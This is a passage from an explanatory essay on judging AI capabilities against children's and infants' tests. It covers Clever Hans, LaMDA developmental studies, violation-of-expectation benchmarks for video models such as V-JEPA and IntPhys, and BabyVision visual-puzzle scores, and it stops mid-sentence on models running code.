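People readily see a mind behind fluent behaviour. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed this problem in a 2025 keynote at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, published as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. One of Mitchell's examples is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. Observers first suspected the trainer of supplying the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was absent, and a 1904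 study concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine.

The psychologist Oscar Pfungst worked out by 1907 that the horse, Hans, had learned to read slight changes in the questioner's expression that showed when to stop tapping. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. The changes were involuntary, and Hans could still read them on Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

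Testing the horse Clever Hans without his trainer ruled out a hoax, but other questioners were still unintentionally cueing the answers. Pfungst's controls worked because they removed one possible source of information at a time. Frank gives a similar example for theory of mind. Researchers often compare a story about a person with a false belief to one about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. Both require the reader to keep track of outdated information, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. A model that fails on both may have trouble following the story.

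Kosoy and colleagues kept the original experiments' control questions and gave LaMDA zero whenever it failed one. They also had two coders from outside the project score every answer, so the team's hopes were less likely to affect the scores. These precautions reduce the risk of reading too much into a model's behaviour, but they don't help if psychologists have read too much into the children's.

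This may have happened with the helper and hinderer experiment, which Mitchell describes. In 2007 researchers showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and infants nearly always reached for the helper. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, but not after being hindered. When it bounced in both cases, infants chose the two characters equally often. In 2015 the original study's first author replied that the new displays might have obscured the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

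The year before that replication was published, Kosoy and colleagues reported LaMDA's only perfect score, on a text version of a helper and hinderer task. They took the score as a sign that LaMDA responds to social behaviour as children do, but the model may have matched a preference that infants don't have.

Observers can also underestimate ability when they see a failure. Researchers have long debated whether children fail some tests because they lack the ability being tested or because the task makes other demands on them. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply this distinction to models. For example, a researcher can test grammar by asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Models often do better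 on the second test, because the first also requires them to make an explicit judgement about grammar. A researcher who only asked the question might wrongly conclude that the model had not learned the rule.

### Self-report

Kosoy and colleagues point out that nobody would judge a child's reasoning from conversation alone, yet people often judge language models this way. Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure where they look or what they reach for. Young children can answer by pointing to a picture. In DevBench, Tan and colleagues favour such responses because they show what children understand without the memory and motor demands of speech. *SEDRo* (2020), a project on simulated environments for developmental robotics, recommends infant methods for agents that have no language and adds that these methods come with milestones, which tests of adult perception lack. Asking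 a fluent chatbot to choose between pictures has a different benefit, because the model can't earn credit just by sounding thoughtful.

Infant experiments are designed to avoid relying on self-report, but researchers can lose this benefit when they turn an experiment into text. Where the original study measured looking time or visual preference, Kosoy and colleagues asked LaMDA what it preferred. In the helper experiment, infants reached for a character, while LaMDA only stated a preference.

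A non-verbal answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Mitchell's group gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, grid puzzles that each involved one basic concept, such as horizontal versus vertical, and asked for both the finished grid and the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. When the models got it right, they did so about 70% of the time, and some of their other rules relied on the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours in the text version. The models' explanations were informative in this study because the rules they stated almost always matched the grids they produced. It seems best to score the choice and then check the explanation against it.

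### Schooling and specialist knowledge

People who have studied a subject do better on an expert exam, and a language model has in effect read the textbooks. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and co-author of the LaMDA study, writes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that adults may use knowledge they already have, while children construct theirs from experience. Many classic experiments therefore use objects or words that are new to every child, and test knowledge that children have well before school.

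The best-known invented word is "blicket", for an object that sets off a machine. Children have never heard it, so they have to work out from the evidence which objects are blickets. By 2023 the word was common in the research literature, and LaMDA cited papers about it in pilot tests, so Kosoy and colleagues replaced it with "Zerpda". They also changed names, objects and colours in other experiments. After the change, LaMDA confidently identified the Zerpda as a bright blue wig.

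Simple, new materials reduce the advantage of specialist knowledge, but a task that is new to a child may be familiar to a model, and each published study that uses the task makes this more likely. Some children's tests also depend on schooling. LEVANTE's mathematics items go up to fractions, so a ten-year-old's score partly reflects what they were taught at school.

### Answer-position habits

Psychologists counterbalance tests by placing the correct answer equally often in each position, to control for position habits such as always choosing the left-hand picture. LEVANTE-bench reordered the options for the same purpose.

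A system can also favour one kind of answer. Moore and colleagues tested systems on whether an object moves along a continuous path, and all of them were more likely to call a possible event implausible than an impossible one plausible. A system that answers "implausible" 80% of the time, whatever it sees, will correctly reject 80% of the impossible events, which looks like a fair grasp of physics. But it will accept only 20% of the possible ones, so with equal numbers of each it will score 50%. Moore and colleagues also included scenes in which hardly anything happens, so they can measure how often a system calls a scene plausible when there is little to judge, and adjust for that.

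Experiments with adults also commonly use counterbalancing and control conditions, so a well-designed adult test can have the same protection. Children's tests add simple materials, short instructions and data on how people with little knowledge perform. But many AI benchmarks use the materials without the data. Of the six earlier benchmarks that Tan and colleagues classed as developmental in 2024, only one came with data from children. In the LaMDA study, one of the other five, the top score was for "equal proficiency to a child", although the study included no data from children.

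### Which children?

Good experimental design can't correct for a narrow choice of children. *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development* (Stengelin, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of publications on child development come from North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. The families who take part tend to be urban, educated and fairly well off. Stengelin argues that developmental psychologists may be especially likely to overlook this because they assume that culture has had little time to affect an infant.

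Culture affects even well-known milestones. Children in many post-industrial societies begin to pass false-belief tasks at around age four. In societies where adults talk less about what people think and feel, children often pass much later, and they differ more from one another. On some other tasks, children in post-industrial societies do worse. Their preschoolers struggle to wait to eat a marshmallow in order to get a bigger reward, while children of the Nso people in Cameroon find waiting much easier.

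A model that "reaches the level of a four-year-old" on false-belief tasks has therefore matched four-year-olds from certain societies. The order of milestones may also vary between societies. *The kleineWeltentdecker App*, which describes a smartphone diary for parents, acknowledges that the app asks about skills in a partly Western order and that children elsewhere may develop them in a different one. This weakens the argument that a known order helps to locate a model's failure.

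Reliance on English narrows the evidence further. Blasi, Henrich and colleagues (2022), in *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science*, point out that English is one of roughly 7,000 languages and unlike most of them. Some psychologists have proposed that from about age two all children readily use shape to work out what a word means, but this preference may not arise in children who speak Tsimane, a language of Bolivia. Children also do better on false-belief tasks once they have mastered sentences that put one clause inside another, such as "Aaliyah believed that they wanted to offer her a raise". Blasi and colleagues ask whether the tasks are biased against speakers of languages that seldom use this construction. Mandarin, by contrast, has a verb, *yiwei*, that means "falsely believes".

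Language models, like the children in most developmental studies, learn mostly from English and a handful of other languages. A model and a group of American children may give similar answers partly because they share a language, and testing more American children wouldn't reveal that.

Switching to adults would not solve the problem of unrepresentative samples. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (2026) examined 1,293 samples across five areas of psychology and found that 67.6% of participants came from Western countries, while 13.1% of studies did not report a country. Researchers can at least describe the children they tested and collect data in more places. LEVANTE has made a start by collecting data in three countries, whereas the children in BabyVision's comparison all came from one school.

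### Is a human standard fair to a machine?

Even with better samples of children, models would still be judged by a human standard, which may be unfair to systems that work differently. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use "anthropocentric bias" to mean judging models by human standards without good reason and refusing to recognise real abilities that differ from our own. They describe two forms of this bias.

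A failure doesn't always show a lack of ability. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The amount of computation can matter too. Some models fail a problem when they have to answer at once but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps.

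Evaluators can also wrongly dismiss a model's success because it used an unfamiliar method. The test is whether the method works on new cases. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it will fail on sums outside the table, but one that has learned a general procedure can, even if no person adds that way.

A researcher who compares a model with children may treat a failed milestone as proof that the model lacks something basic, or discount its success on a task children master late because it fails one they master early. The comparison can also encourage people to think of a model as an immature person who will grow out of its mistakes, a view that test scores don't support.

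One objection to Millière and Rathkopf is that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and that models learn from human text, so a human standard is the only suitable one. They reply that research has to start from human abilities but doesn't have to end there. Researchers can use human abilities to decide what to look for first, without requiring every thinking system to have them. This fits well with Frank's original proposal, which treats children's tests as a source of experiments. It fits less well with age equivalents, which can't describe an ability that children don't have.

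Researchers who study animals have long dealt with the problem that a subject can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal's body and watches whether the animal uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal may fail because it doesn't recognise itself, or because it doesn't care about the mark. Comparative psychologists therefore aim for "species-fair" comparisons, in which the task places similar demands on each species even if the procedure differs. Similarly, Frank (2023) points out that language models often get complex reasoning problems while children get simple tasks with plenty of support, and calls for synchronised evaluation of the two.

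Adjusting a test to suit a model makes it easier to excuse the model's failures, because after any poor result researchers can suggest another task demand that might have hidden the ability. Hu and Frank's work offers a reasonable standard of evidence, which is to remove the suspected demand and see whether the score rises. If the change gives the model extra help, such as worked examples, the children should get similar help before anyone compares the scores.

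## Can machines be tested the way infants are?

Researchers can test video models with a method that psychologists use on infants, and some models pass the simpler tests. In this method, called violation of expectation, psychologists infer what infants expect from how long they look at an event that should not happen. For a model, researchers instead measure its error in predicting the event. That error can also change with an object's colour or movement, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

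### Testing infants

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, tested 11-month-olds over Zoom with short animations of simple shapes. One task went like this:

1. The infant watches eight animations in which a shape moves to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place each time. This is the familiarisation.
2. The two objects swap places.
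3. The infant watches two test animations. In one, the shape goes to its usual object in the new place. In the other, it goes to the usual place and so reaches the other object.
4. An experimenter times how long the infant looks at each animation, stopping when the infant looks away for two seconds.

On average, the infants looked longer when the shape went to the other object. Stojnić and colleagues concluded that infants expect an agent to pursue an object rather than a location. The experimenter did not know which animation was playing, and parents had to close their eyes, which made it harder for either to cue the infant as people had cued Clever Hans.

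The unexpected ending repeats the familiar movement, while the expected one looks new. An infant who simply preferred new sights would therefore look longer at the expected ending.

Researchers test infants' physical knowledge by showing them a possible event and a matching impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They then compare how long the infants look at each.

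### From looking time to prediction error

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied the method to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. One network turns the video into lists of numbers, called representations, and another predicts the representations of the hidden parts rather than their pixels.

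To test the model, researchers give it the first few frames of a video and compare its prediction for the next frames with the representation of what the video actually shows. If the prediction is p₁, p₂, … pₙ and the actual representation is r₁, r₂, … rₙ, the "surprise" is the average absolute difference,

S = (|p₁ − r₁| + |p₂ − r₂| + … + |pₙ − rₙ|) / n.

They repeat this throughout the video and average the results. The model gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher average, so guessing would score 50%.

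The differences in surprise, measured as prediction error, are small. On object permanence, V-JEPA's error averaged about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, with a standard deviation of 0.016 among the possible videos. A busy possible scene can easily produce more error than a quiet impossible one, so researchers prefer to compare two videos that are identical apart from the impossible event.

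If a model assigns probabilities to events, researchers can instead measure surprise from those probabilities, usually as −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to what happened. An event with a probability of 1/2 scores 0.69, and one with a probability of 1/100 scores 4.6.

Most vision-language models return only text, so Garrido and colleagues showed them both videos and asked which was impossible. For one such model, Qwen2-VL-72B, the researchers could also read the probabilities it gave to its two possible answers, which were often close to even.

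*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind these scores: if a model's predictions capture real physics, plausible videos should produce less surprise than implausible ones. But to credit a model with physical knowledge, researchers have to infer the reverse, that lower surprise at plausible videos means the model's predictions capture real physics. That inference is safe only if they have ruled out other reasons for the lower surprise.

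### IntPhys, PLATO and InfLevel

IntPhys, which Riochet and colleagues first released in 2018, uses computer-generated videos to test object permanence, shape constancy and continuity (objects don't jump from place to place). Its training videos show only possible scenes, according to *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), so a model can't learn from labelled examples of impossible events.

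The videos come in sets of four. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) explains the design with a ball rolling down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course; otherwise it should roll straight on. Each set shows both movements with and without the brick, so each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. A model whose error is always higher when the ball changes course is right only when there is no brick, so it scores 50%.

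The IntPhys benchmark takes its method from infant research, but its human scores come from adults recruited online, so comparing a model with those scores doesn't show what age of child the model performs like.

In 2022, Piloto and colleagues introduced PLATO, a model that represents a scene as separate objects and learns from video how they behave. Bordes and colleagues cite it among systems that rely on built-in help, such as masks that mark which pixels belong to which object. Infants have to find the objects themselves, so a model that succeeds with masks has shown only part of what infants can do. PLATO came with a test set called Physical Concepts, which covers five principles. Researchers still use it on newer models.

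InfLevel, published by Weihs and colleagues the same year, uses film of real objects. Its main part has about 4,000 videos testing object permanence, gravity and solidity (the principle that solid objects can't pass through one another). For gravity and solidity, the model must first watch a clip that introduces the objects. According to Garrido and colleagues, the task is impossible without this clip, and the models they tested lacked the memory to use it. A low score on those two properties may therefore be weak evidence that a model doesn't understand them.

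### DARPA's Machine Common Sense program

When DARPA announced Machine Common Sense in October 2018, BigDATAwire's *DARPA Embraces ‘Common Sense’ Approach to AI* (2018) described two strands, one for systems that learn from experience like a child and one for systems that learn by reading. The first strand aimed to match the cognitive abilities of an 18-month-old, according to The Wire. DARPA (2022) divided these abilities into the domains of objects, agents and places.

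Moore and colleagues' set of tests for the program, called PIAGET, had eight tasks based on violation of expectation by 2022. The object permanence task varies the object, what happens to it and how it moves. The object can be familiar, have a new size or have a new shape. It may behave normally, vanish or appear from nowhere. It can slide across the scene, slide while also moving nearer or farther, or fly in from offscreen. That gives 27 combinations, each in 50 versions that differ in details such as the walls and floors.

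The test has separate conditions for objects vanishing and appearing because infants are more likely to notice a disappearance, while adults are more likely to notice an appearance. The results could suggest whether a system is more like an infant or an adult. The software let developers generate training scenes, but only possible ones that lacked some of the shapes and movements used in the test.

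Another task tests continuity. An object passes behind two screens, and in the impossible version it does not appear in the gap between them. On possible scenes, the program's systems did better on average when there were no screens. They also handled objects moving in a straight line better than objects thrown in an arc, and some systems coped with new objects much better than others. On this task, Moore and colleagues found the bias towards answering "implausible".

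These results describe the systems' strengths and weaknesses, but Moore and colleagues did not compare the systems' scores with those of 18-month-olds. In June 2022 DARPA reported that robots trained only in simulation had improved at grasping objects, adapting to obstacles and changing their gait. That is useful progress, but it doesn't show that any system had the abilities of an 18-month-old.

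### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Another team in the program, Stojnić and colleagues, compared models directly with infants. They tested 11-month-olds on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which has six tasks about agents and their goals. In the main experiment, between 47 and 49 infants took each task. The team gave the same animations to three neural networks that had trained on thousands of similar animations with expected endings. Two networks predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next video frame.

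| Task | Unexpected event | Infants | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The agent goes to a new object after the objects swap places | Looked longer | One expected the old place; two had no clear expectation |
| Multi-agent | The familiar agent, not a newcomer, chooses a new object | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Inaccessible goal | The agent chooses a new object although it can still reach the old one | No clear difference | One had higher error |
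| Efficient agent | The agent takes a detour after the obstacle has gone | Looked longer | Higher error |
| Inefficient agent | An agent that always took needless detours takes another | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key it no longer needs | No clear difference | Higher error, but only in some scenes |

Stojnić and colleagues concluded that the networks lacked key principles that infants have. The goal-directed task supports this best, because infants tracked the object in two experiments and none of the networks did. But the infants' preference in the main experiment was only just statistically significant (p = .049).

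The case for a difference on the inefficient-agent task is weaker. Stojnić and colleagues argue that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to become efficient in new surroundings, but the infants showed no reliable preference in that task. The argument relies partly on finding no significant difference between that task and the efficient-agent task, which could also happen if the experiment was too small to detect one.

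The team also calculated the distance between each network's pattern of surprise and the infants' pattern. The distances ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. A hypothetical model with zero surprise on every task had a distance of only 0.143, closer to the infants than any of the networks. This was largely because the infants showed no clear preference on four of the six tasks, so matching them on those tasks means little.

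### Video models since 2025

The results described so far are mostly of historical interest, because the systems were small or built for a particular task. V-JEPA learned from general video, including cooking tutorials. In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues reported that it scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on a simulated benchmark called GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. On IntPhys's private test set, it did at least as well as adults on every property. VideoMAEv2, a model that predicts pixels, scored close to chance, as did the vision-language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

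Garrido and colleagues also tested untrained networks, whose settings are random, a control that is impossible with infants. These networks averaged 58.4% on GRASP's test of support, which means that the videos contained clues unrelated to physical knowledge. A smaller V-JEPA scored 98.1% on the same test, so those clues can't explain most of its success. But on GRASP's tests of colour constancy, solidity and collisions, this model did not do significantly better than the untrained networks.

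The team argues that these results challenge the idea that a system needs built-in core knowledge to understand physics. A version of V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70% on every IntPhys property. However, training repeated those hours about 2,000 times on average, so the model processed the equivalent of about 30 years of video. The result shows that a machine can learn to tell these videos apart without built-in knowledge of objects, but it doesn't show how infants come to do so.

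The choice of how many frames V-JEPA gets before it makes a prediction is also a problem, because the best number differs between physical properties. For GRASP and InfLevel, Garrido and colleagues used the number that gave the best score on each property. They acknowledge that nobody tells infants which property an experiment is testing, and they report that using one setting throughout lowered V-JEPA's scores only a little.

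*Time-JEPA* (2026) reports a much larger effect. With two frames of context for every property, the original V-JEPA scored 50.7% on GRASP, about the same as guessing, while the paper's own model scored 57.8%. The two evaluations may have used different versions of V-JEPA, so the fixed setting may not explain all of the drop from 66%. But until someone explains the gap, the GRASP score is weaker evidence than the IntPhys score.

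IntPhys 2, which Bordes and colleagues released in June 2025, is much harder. It has 1,416 realistic videos testing permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). Objects stay out of view for longer, and in many scenes they disappear because the camera moves. To reduce contamination, the team kept the answers to 344 videos private.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
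|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Cosmos 4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Adults | | 96.4% |

V-JEPA's score fell from nearly perfect to nearly chance. Bordes and colleagues suggest that one reason is short-term memory, since the model has to keep track of an object for longer than its few seconds of video allow. The comparison with adults already favored the models. The table shows each model's best result over several settings, while the adults' score is a majority vote of three people. The adults also judged videos one at a time, which is harder than picking the impossible one from a pair.

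These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how the vision-language models of late 2026, such as Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra, would do. The four principles come from research on young children, but the human scores again come from adults, so these data don't show whether a one-year-old would do well on IntPhys 2, with its moving cameras and cluttered scenes.

In 2026, several teams asked whether video models contain physical information that their prediction errors don't reveal. They trained probes, small programs that try to sort possible from impossible videos using a model's internal representations. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on IntPhys 2 scored roughly 55% to 68%, whether the model was built to generate videos or to represent them.

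A model's score depends heavily on the type of probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 41% with the simplest probe, 57% with a small neural network and 78% with a probe that could compare moments in time. These figures are all multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test had only about 51 items, so each item changes the score by about two points. A probe also learns from labelled impossible events, which infants never get. Its score shows what a trained program can extract from the model, and is weaker evidence of what the model itself predicts.

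Easier tests still produce very high scores. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on video from children's head-mounted cameras scored nearly 100% on most parts of a short test of hands moving objects. The test leaves out object permanence because the model works with two frames at a time.

### What else changes prediction error?

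If prediction error measures physical surprise, it should rise when an event becomes impossible and stay about the same when only irrelevant details change. In November 2026, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev tested this on V-JEPA 2 in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

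| Setting | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling | Higher average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible | Ball stops |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible | Ball stops |

V-JEPA 2's error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. A researcher who tested only the opening would have concluded that the model had learned that unsupported objects fall. But with the platform, its error was higher for a ball landing normally than for one passing through a solid surface.

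Hristov and colleagues then set a fixed cut-off, above which an event counted as impossible. Accuracy with this cut-off was 53.9%, averaged over possible and impossible events, and about 69% of the possible events were classed as impossible. Moore and colleagues found a similar bias in earlier systems.

Other changes had odd effects too. In a separate set of videos, repeating a single frame so that nothing moved often produced more error than the original video. Shifting the colours throughout a video lowered the error. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes a smaller model, had reported more surprise when objects teleported. Hristov and colleagues found that the model's error also rose when an object changed colour, although the simulated physics was the same.

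The ball experiment shows that testing a model with a single kind of matched pair isn't enough. But it used only one family of simulated scenes, and it doesn't prove that V-JEPA 2 lacks physical knowledge. In the same paper, probes on the model's representations scored 58%, somewhat better than chance. The experiment also doesn't undermine V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys, which uses the same kind of crossed design, because a model that reacted only to stopping would have scored 50% there.

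A model can also get the right answer because of prediction error in a part of the video unrelated to the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible event became visible, then compared the error there with the usual measure, which is the error over the whole predicted part of the video. On the continuity videos from PLATO's test set, a version of V-JEPA trained on infants' head-camera video scored about 80% by the usual measure but 54% at the marked places. Most of its apparent success came from error elsewhere in the scene. A larger model, trained on general video, rose from about 68% to 73%, which is better evidence that it had detected the impossible event.

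### What does a long look show?

Psychologists have a similar dispute about infants. Some, including core knowledge theorists such as Spelke, think infants look longer at an impossible event because it violates what they know about objects or agents. Others suspect simpler causes, such as a preference for certain movements or for something new. Familiarisation gives infants time to get used to the display, but Garrido and colleagues note that it only partly controls for these causes.

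Infants sometimes look longer at familiar things, especially if they haven't finished taking them in. In Stojnić and colleagues' first task, only the unexpected ending repeated the familiar movement, so a preference for the familiar would produce the same result as a violated expectation.

In the multi-agent task, infants tended to look longer at the expected ending, though not reliably. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants were simply interested in the new agent, which appeared only in that ending. The explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the result. If researchers count long looks at the unexpected event as evidence of knowledge and explain away long looks at the expected one, their theory becomes hard to refute.

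Tests of looking and tests of acting also give conflicting results. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through an obstacle. Yet two-year-olds who have to reach for a falling object reach past the obstacle, to where the object would have landed without it. One explanation is that reaching adds demands, such as planning a movement. Another is that a long look reflects a weaker kind of knowledge, enough to react to an odd outcome but not to predict where the object will be. Moore and colleagues planned active versions of their tests to see whether machines show the same difference. In one, the system has to move to the side of a room where it has seen a reward being hidden.

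Finer measurements can help separate the explanations. Xu and Cai point to a 2016 experiment in which Yeung, Denison and Johnson found a sensitivity by recording which parts of a scene infants looked at. Total looking time had not revealed it. Sirois and Jackson (2012) tracked infants' pupils from moment to moment in an object permanence experiment and found changes that an average over the whole event would have hidden.

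### Is a model's error better evidence than an infant's gaze?

Prediction error is easier to measure than gaze. A researcher can run a model on thousands of videos, change one detail at a time and see where and when the error rises. Infants get bored and look away. Stojnić and colleagues excluded about 12% of their testing sessions and had fewer than fifty infants per task, so they could have missed a small effect.

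But a more precise measurement isn't automatically better evidence of knowledge. Prediction error rises whenever an event is hard to predict, whether or not the event is impossible. Looking time has a similar weakness, since infants look at things for many reasons, but psychologists have spent decades testing alternative explanations and comparing looking with other behaviour. For example, Stahl and Feigenson (2015), whom Stojnić and colleagues cite, found that infants learn and explore more after seeing something unexpected. This suggests that a long look can reflect more than a preference for a certain movement. V-JEPA's settings are fixed after training, so its error on an impossible event doesn't lead it to learn or explore more.

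For now, a high score on one benchmark is weaker evidence than an infant result that has held up across laboratories and different kinds of measurement. It may be as strong as the evidence from a single looking-time experiment, and stronger if the researchers have crossed the events as Hristov and colleagues did, located the error, tested an untrained network and fixed the settings in advance. Those checks are easy to run on a model. Some of them would take years with infants, and testing an untrained network has no infant equivalent.

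## Do models fail visual tasks that young children pass?

In January 2026, most leading vision-language models did worse than three-year-olds on a set of only 20 visual puzzles from the BabyVision benchmark. By July, several models that could run code were solving more than 80% of the full benchmark, though their scores depended partly on what their programs did with the pictures.

### What supports the age claim

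BabyVision's 388 puzzles belong to four families:

- fine-grained discrimination, such as matching a figure to its shadow;
- visual tracking, such as solving a maze or following a line through a tangle;
- spatial perception, such as counting stacked blocks;
- visual pattern recognition, such as choosing the next shape in a sequence of rotations.

To make the puzzles, Chen and colleagues consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standardised tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example images and searched the web for similar ones. Annotators wrote questions for the images, and two experts had to agree on each answer. About two thirds of the puzzles have no answer options, so guessing helps less than on most tests.

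The puzzles resemble children's tests, but they have no age norms. The only people who took all 388 were 16 adults with university degrees. Even they got only 80% on finding identical figures and 78% on unfolding a cube.

The comparison with children used 20 of the puzzles. Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school, had a 45-minute class period to do them. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview consistently outscored the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

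On a 20-item test, 20 percentage points is four puzzles. The full set has 22 types of puzzle, so the children's version must have left out at least two. A model that could solve half of all such puzzles might plausibly score anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on which twenty happened to be chosen.

Chen and colleagues also write that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly", but their own results contradict this. Six-year-olds can't have averaged more than 100%, so Gemini can't have scored much above 80%. The three-year-olds scored lower than Gemini, so they must have missed at least a fifth of the puzzles. Some of those misses may have had little to do with vision. Three-year-olds can't read, so an adult presumably read them the questions, and 45 minutes is a long time for them to concentrate.

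The gap between models and adults is better supported, because it comes from all 388 puzzles. In January 2026 the best model scored 44 points below the adults, and the second-best, GPT-5.2, scored 60 points below them.

### Tangled lines and hidden blocks

One puzzle shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each with a winding line that leads to one of three coloured bins. The lines cross, and the solver has to work out which bin each item goes into. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got the newspaper right but swapped the other two. Its written reasoning described the cup's line as a list of directions (left, down the outside, along the bottom and up to the green bin), but it had switched to another line at a crossing. On the benchmark's line-connecting puzzles, Gemini got 13.2% right and GPT-5.2, the best model on this type, got 31.6%, compared with 89.5% for adults.

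Another puzzle shows a three-dimensional structure with an arrow pointing at one side, and the solver picks the drawing that shows the view from there. On one of these puzzles, Gemini estimated the height of each column, arrived at a profile of 4, 4, 3, 2 and chose the wrong drawing. Overall it got 66.7% of them right, against 93.8% for adults. Counting blocks in a stack was much harder for models, because some blocks are out of sight. Adults got all of these right, and no model got more than about 21%.

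Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". In their account, models turn a picture into something like a description and then reason about the description. "A red car on a road" survives this treatment, but the exact curve of a line doesn't. The pattern of scores gives the idea some support. Models did relatively well on sequences with a rule that is easy to put into words, such as a shape that turns by the same amount each time. (This is a different task from the mental rotation on which every model in LEVANTE-bench scored at about chance.)

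Chen and colleagues also adapted 280 of the puzzles for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture instead of answering in words. The best of the three generators they scored, NanoBanana-Pro, got 18.3%, and none of them solved any of the mazes or line-connecting puzzles. This suggests that a model can fail to follow a line even when it doesn't have to describe it. But it is only weak evidence that putting the picture into words isn't the whole problem, because the generators were different models and a maze route counted only if it matched the reference route exactly.

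### How quickly the scores rose

Developers soon began to report BabyVision scores for new models, often both with and without the ability to run code. Two Chinese companies have published tables of these scores. Moonshot AI released one in July with the launch of Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026), and Alibaba has another on the page for Qwen3.8-27B, where "CI" apparently stands for code interpreter.

| Model | Source | Without code | With code |
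|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Chen and colleagues | 14.2% | |
| GPT-5.2 | Chen and colleagues | 34.4% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Chen and colleagues | 49.7% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi | | 81.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi | | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi | | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Kimi | | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen | 28.9% | |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen | 65.7% | 85.6% |
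| Adults | Chen and colleagues | 94.1% | |

Claude Fable 5 has the best model score in these tables, 90.5% with code, slightly below the adults' 94.1%. Without code, the best model score is 65.7%, by Qwen3.8-27B.

Code explains only part of the rise. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B both have 27 billion parameters, but without code the newer one scored more than twice as high. Better training may have been enough to produce this gain, since Qwen describes the 3.8 models as built on the architecture of its earlier 3.5 models. Chen and colleagues had suggested that progress might need new architectures that keep visual information available throughout the reasoning.

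None of these later scores comes with a new comparison to children. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% on the full set and beat the three-year-olds on the 20 puzzles. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% on the full set without code, so it very probably would beat them too. It is harder to say whether Qwen would match the six-year-olds, because it leads Gemini by 16 points and Gemini trailed them by about 20. These estimates are rough and assume that the 20 puzzles are typical of the 388, but they are a better guide to the best models than January's result.

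Leaderboards can mislead when they omit the test settings. LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, listed Qwen3.5-27B at 44.6% in June 2026. According to Qwen, the newer Qwen3.6-27B scored only 28.9% without code. The newer model may be much worse at these puzzles, but it is more likely that the two scores come from different settings.

### Is it the same test when a model can run code?

A model can use Python to enlarge one corner of a picture, subtract one half from the other to find a difference, or turn a maze into a grid and search it for a route. These uses change the test in different ways. Enlarging a picture makes small details easier to see, as leaning closer does for a child, but the model still has to interpret what it sees. A search program finds the route through the maze itself, so the model only has to recognise that the picture is a maze, separate walls from corridors and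 write the program.

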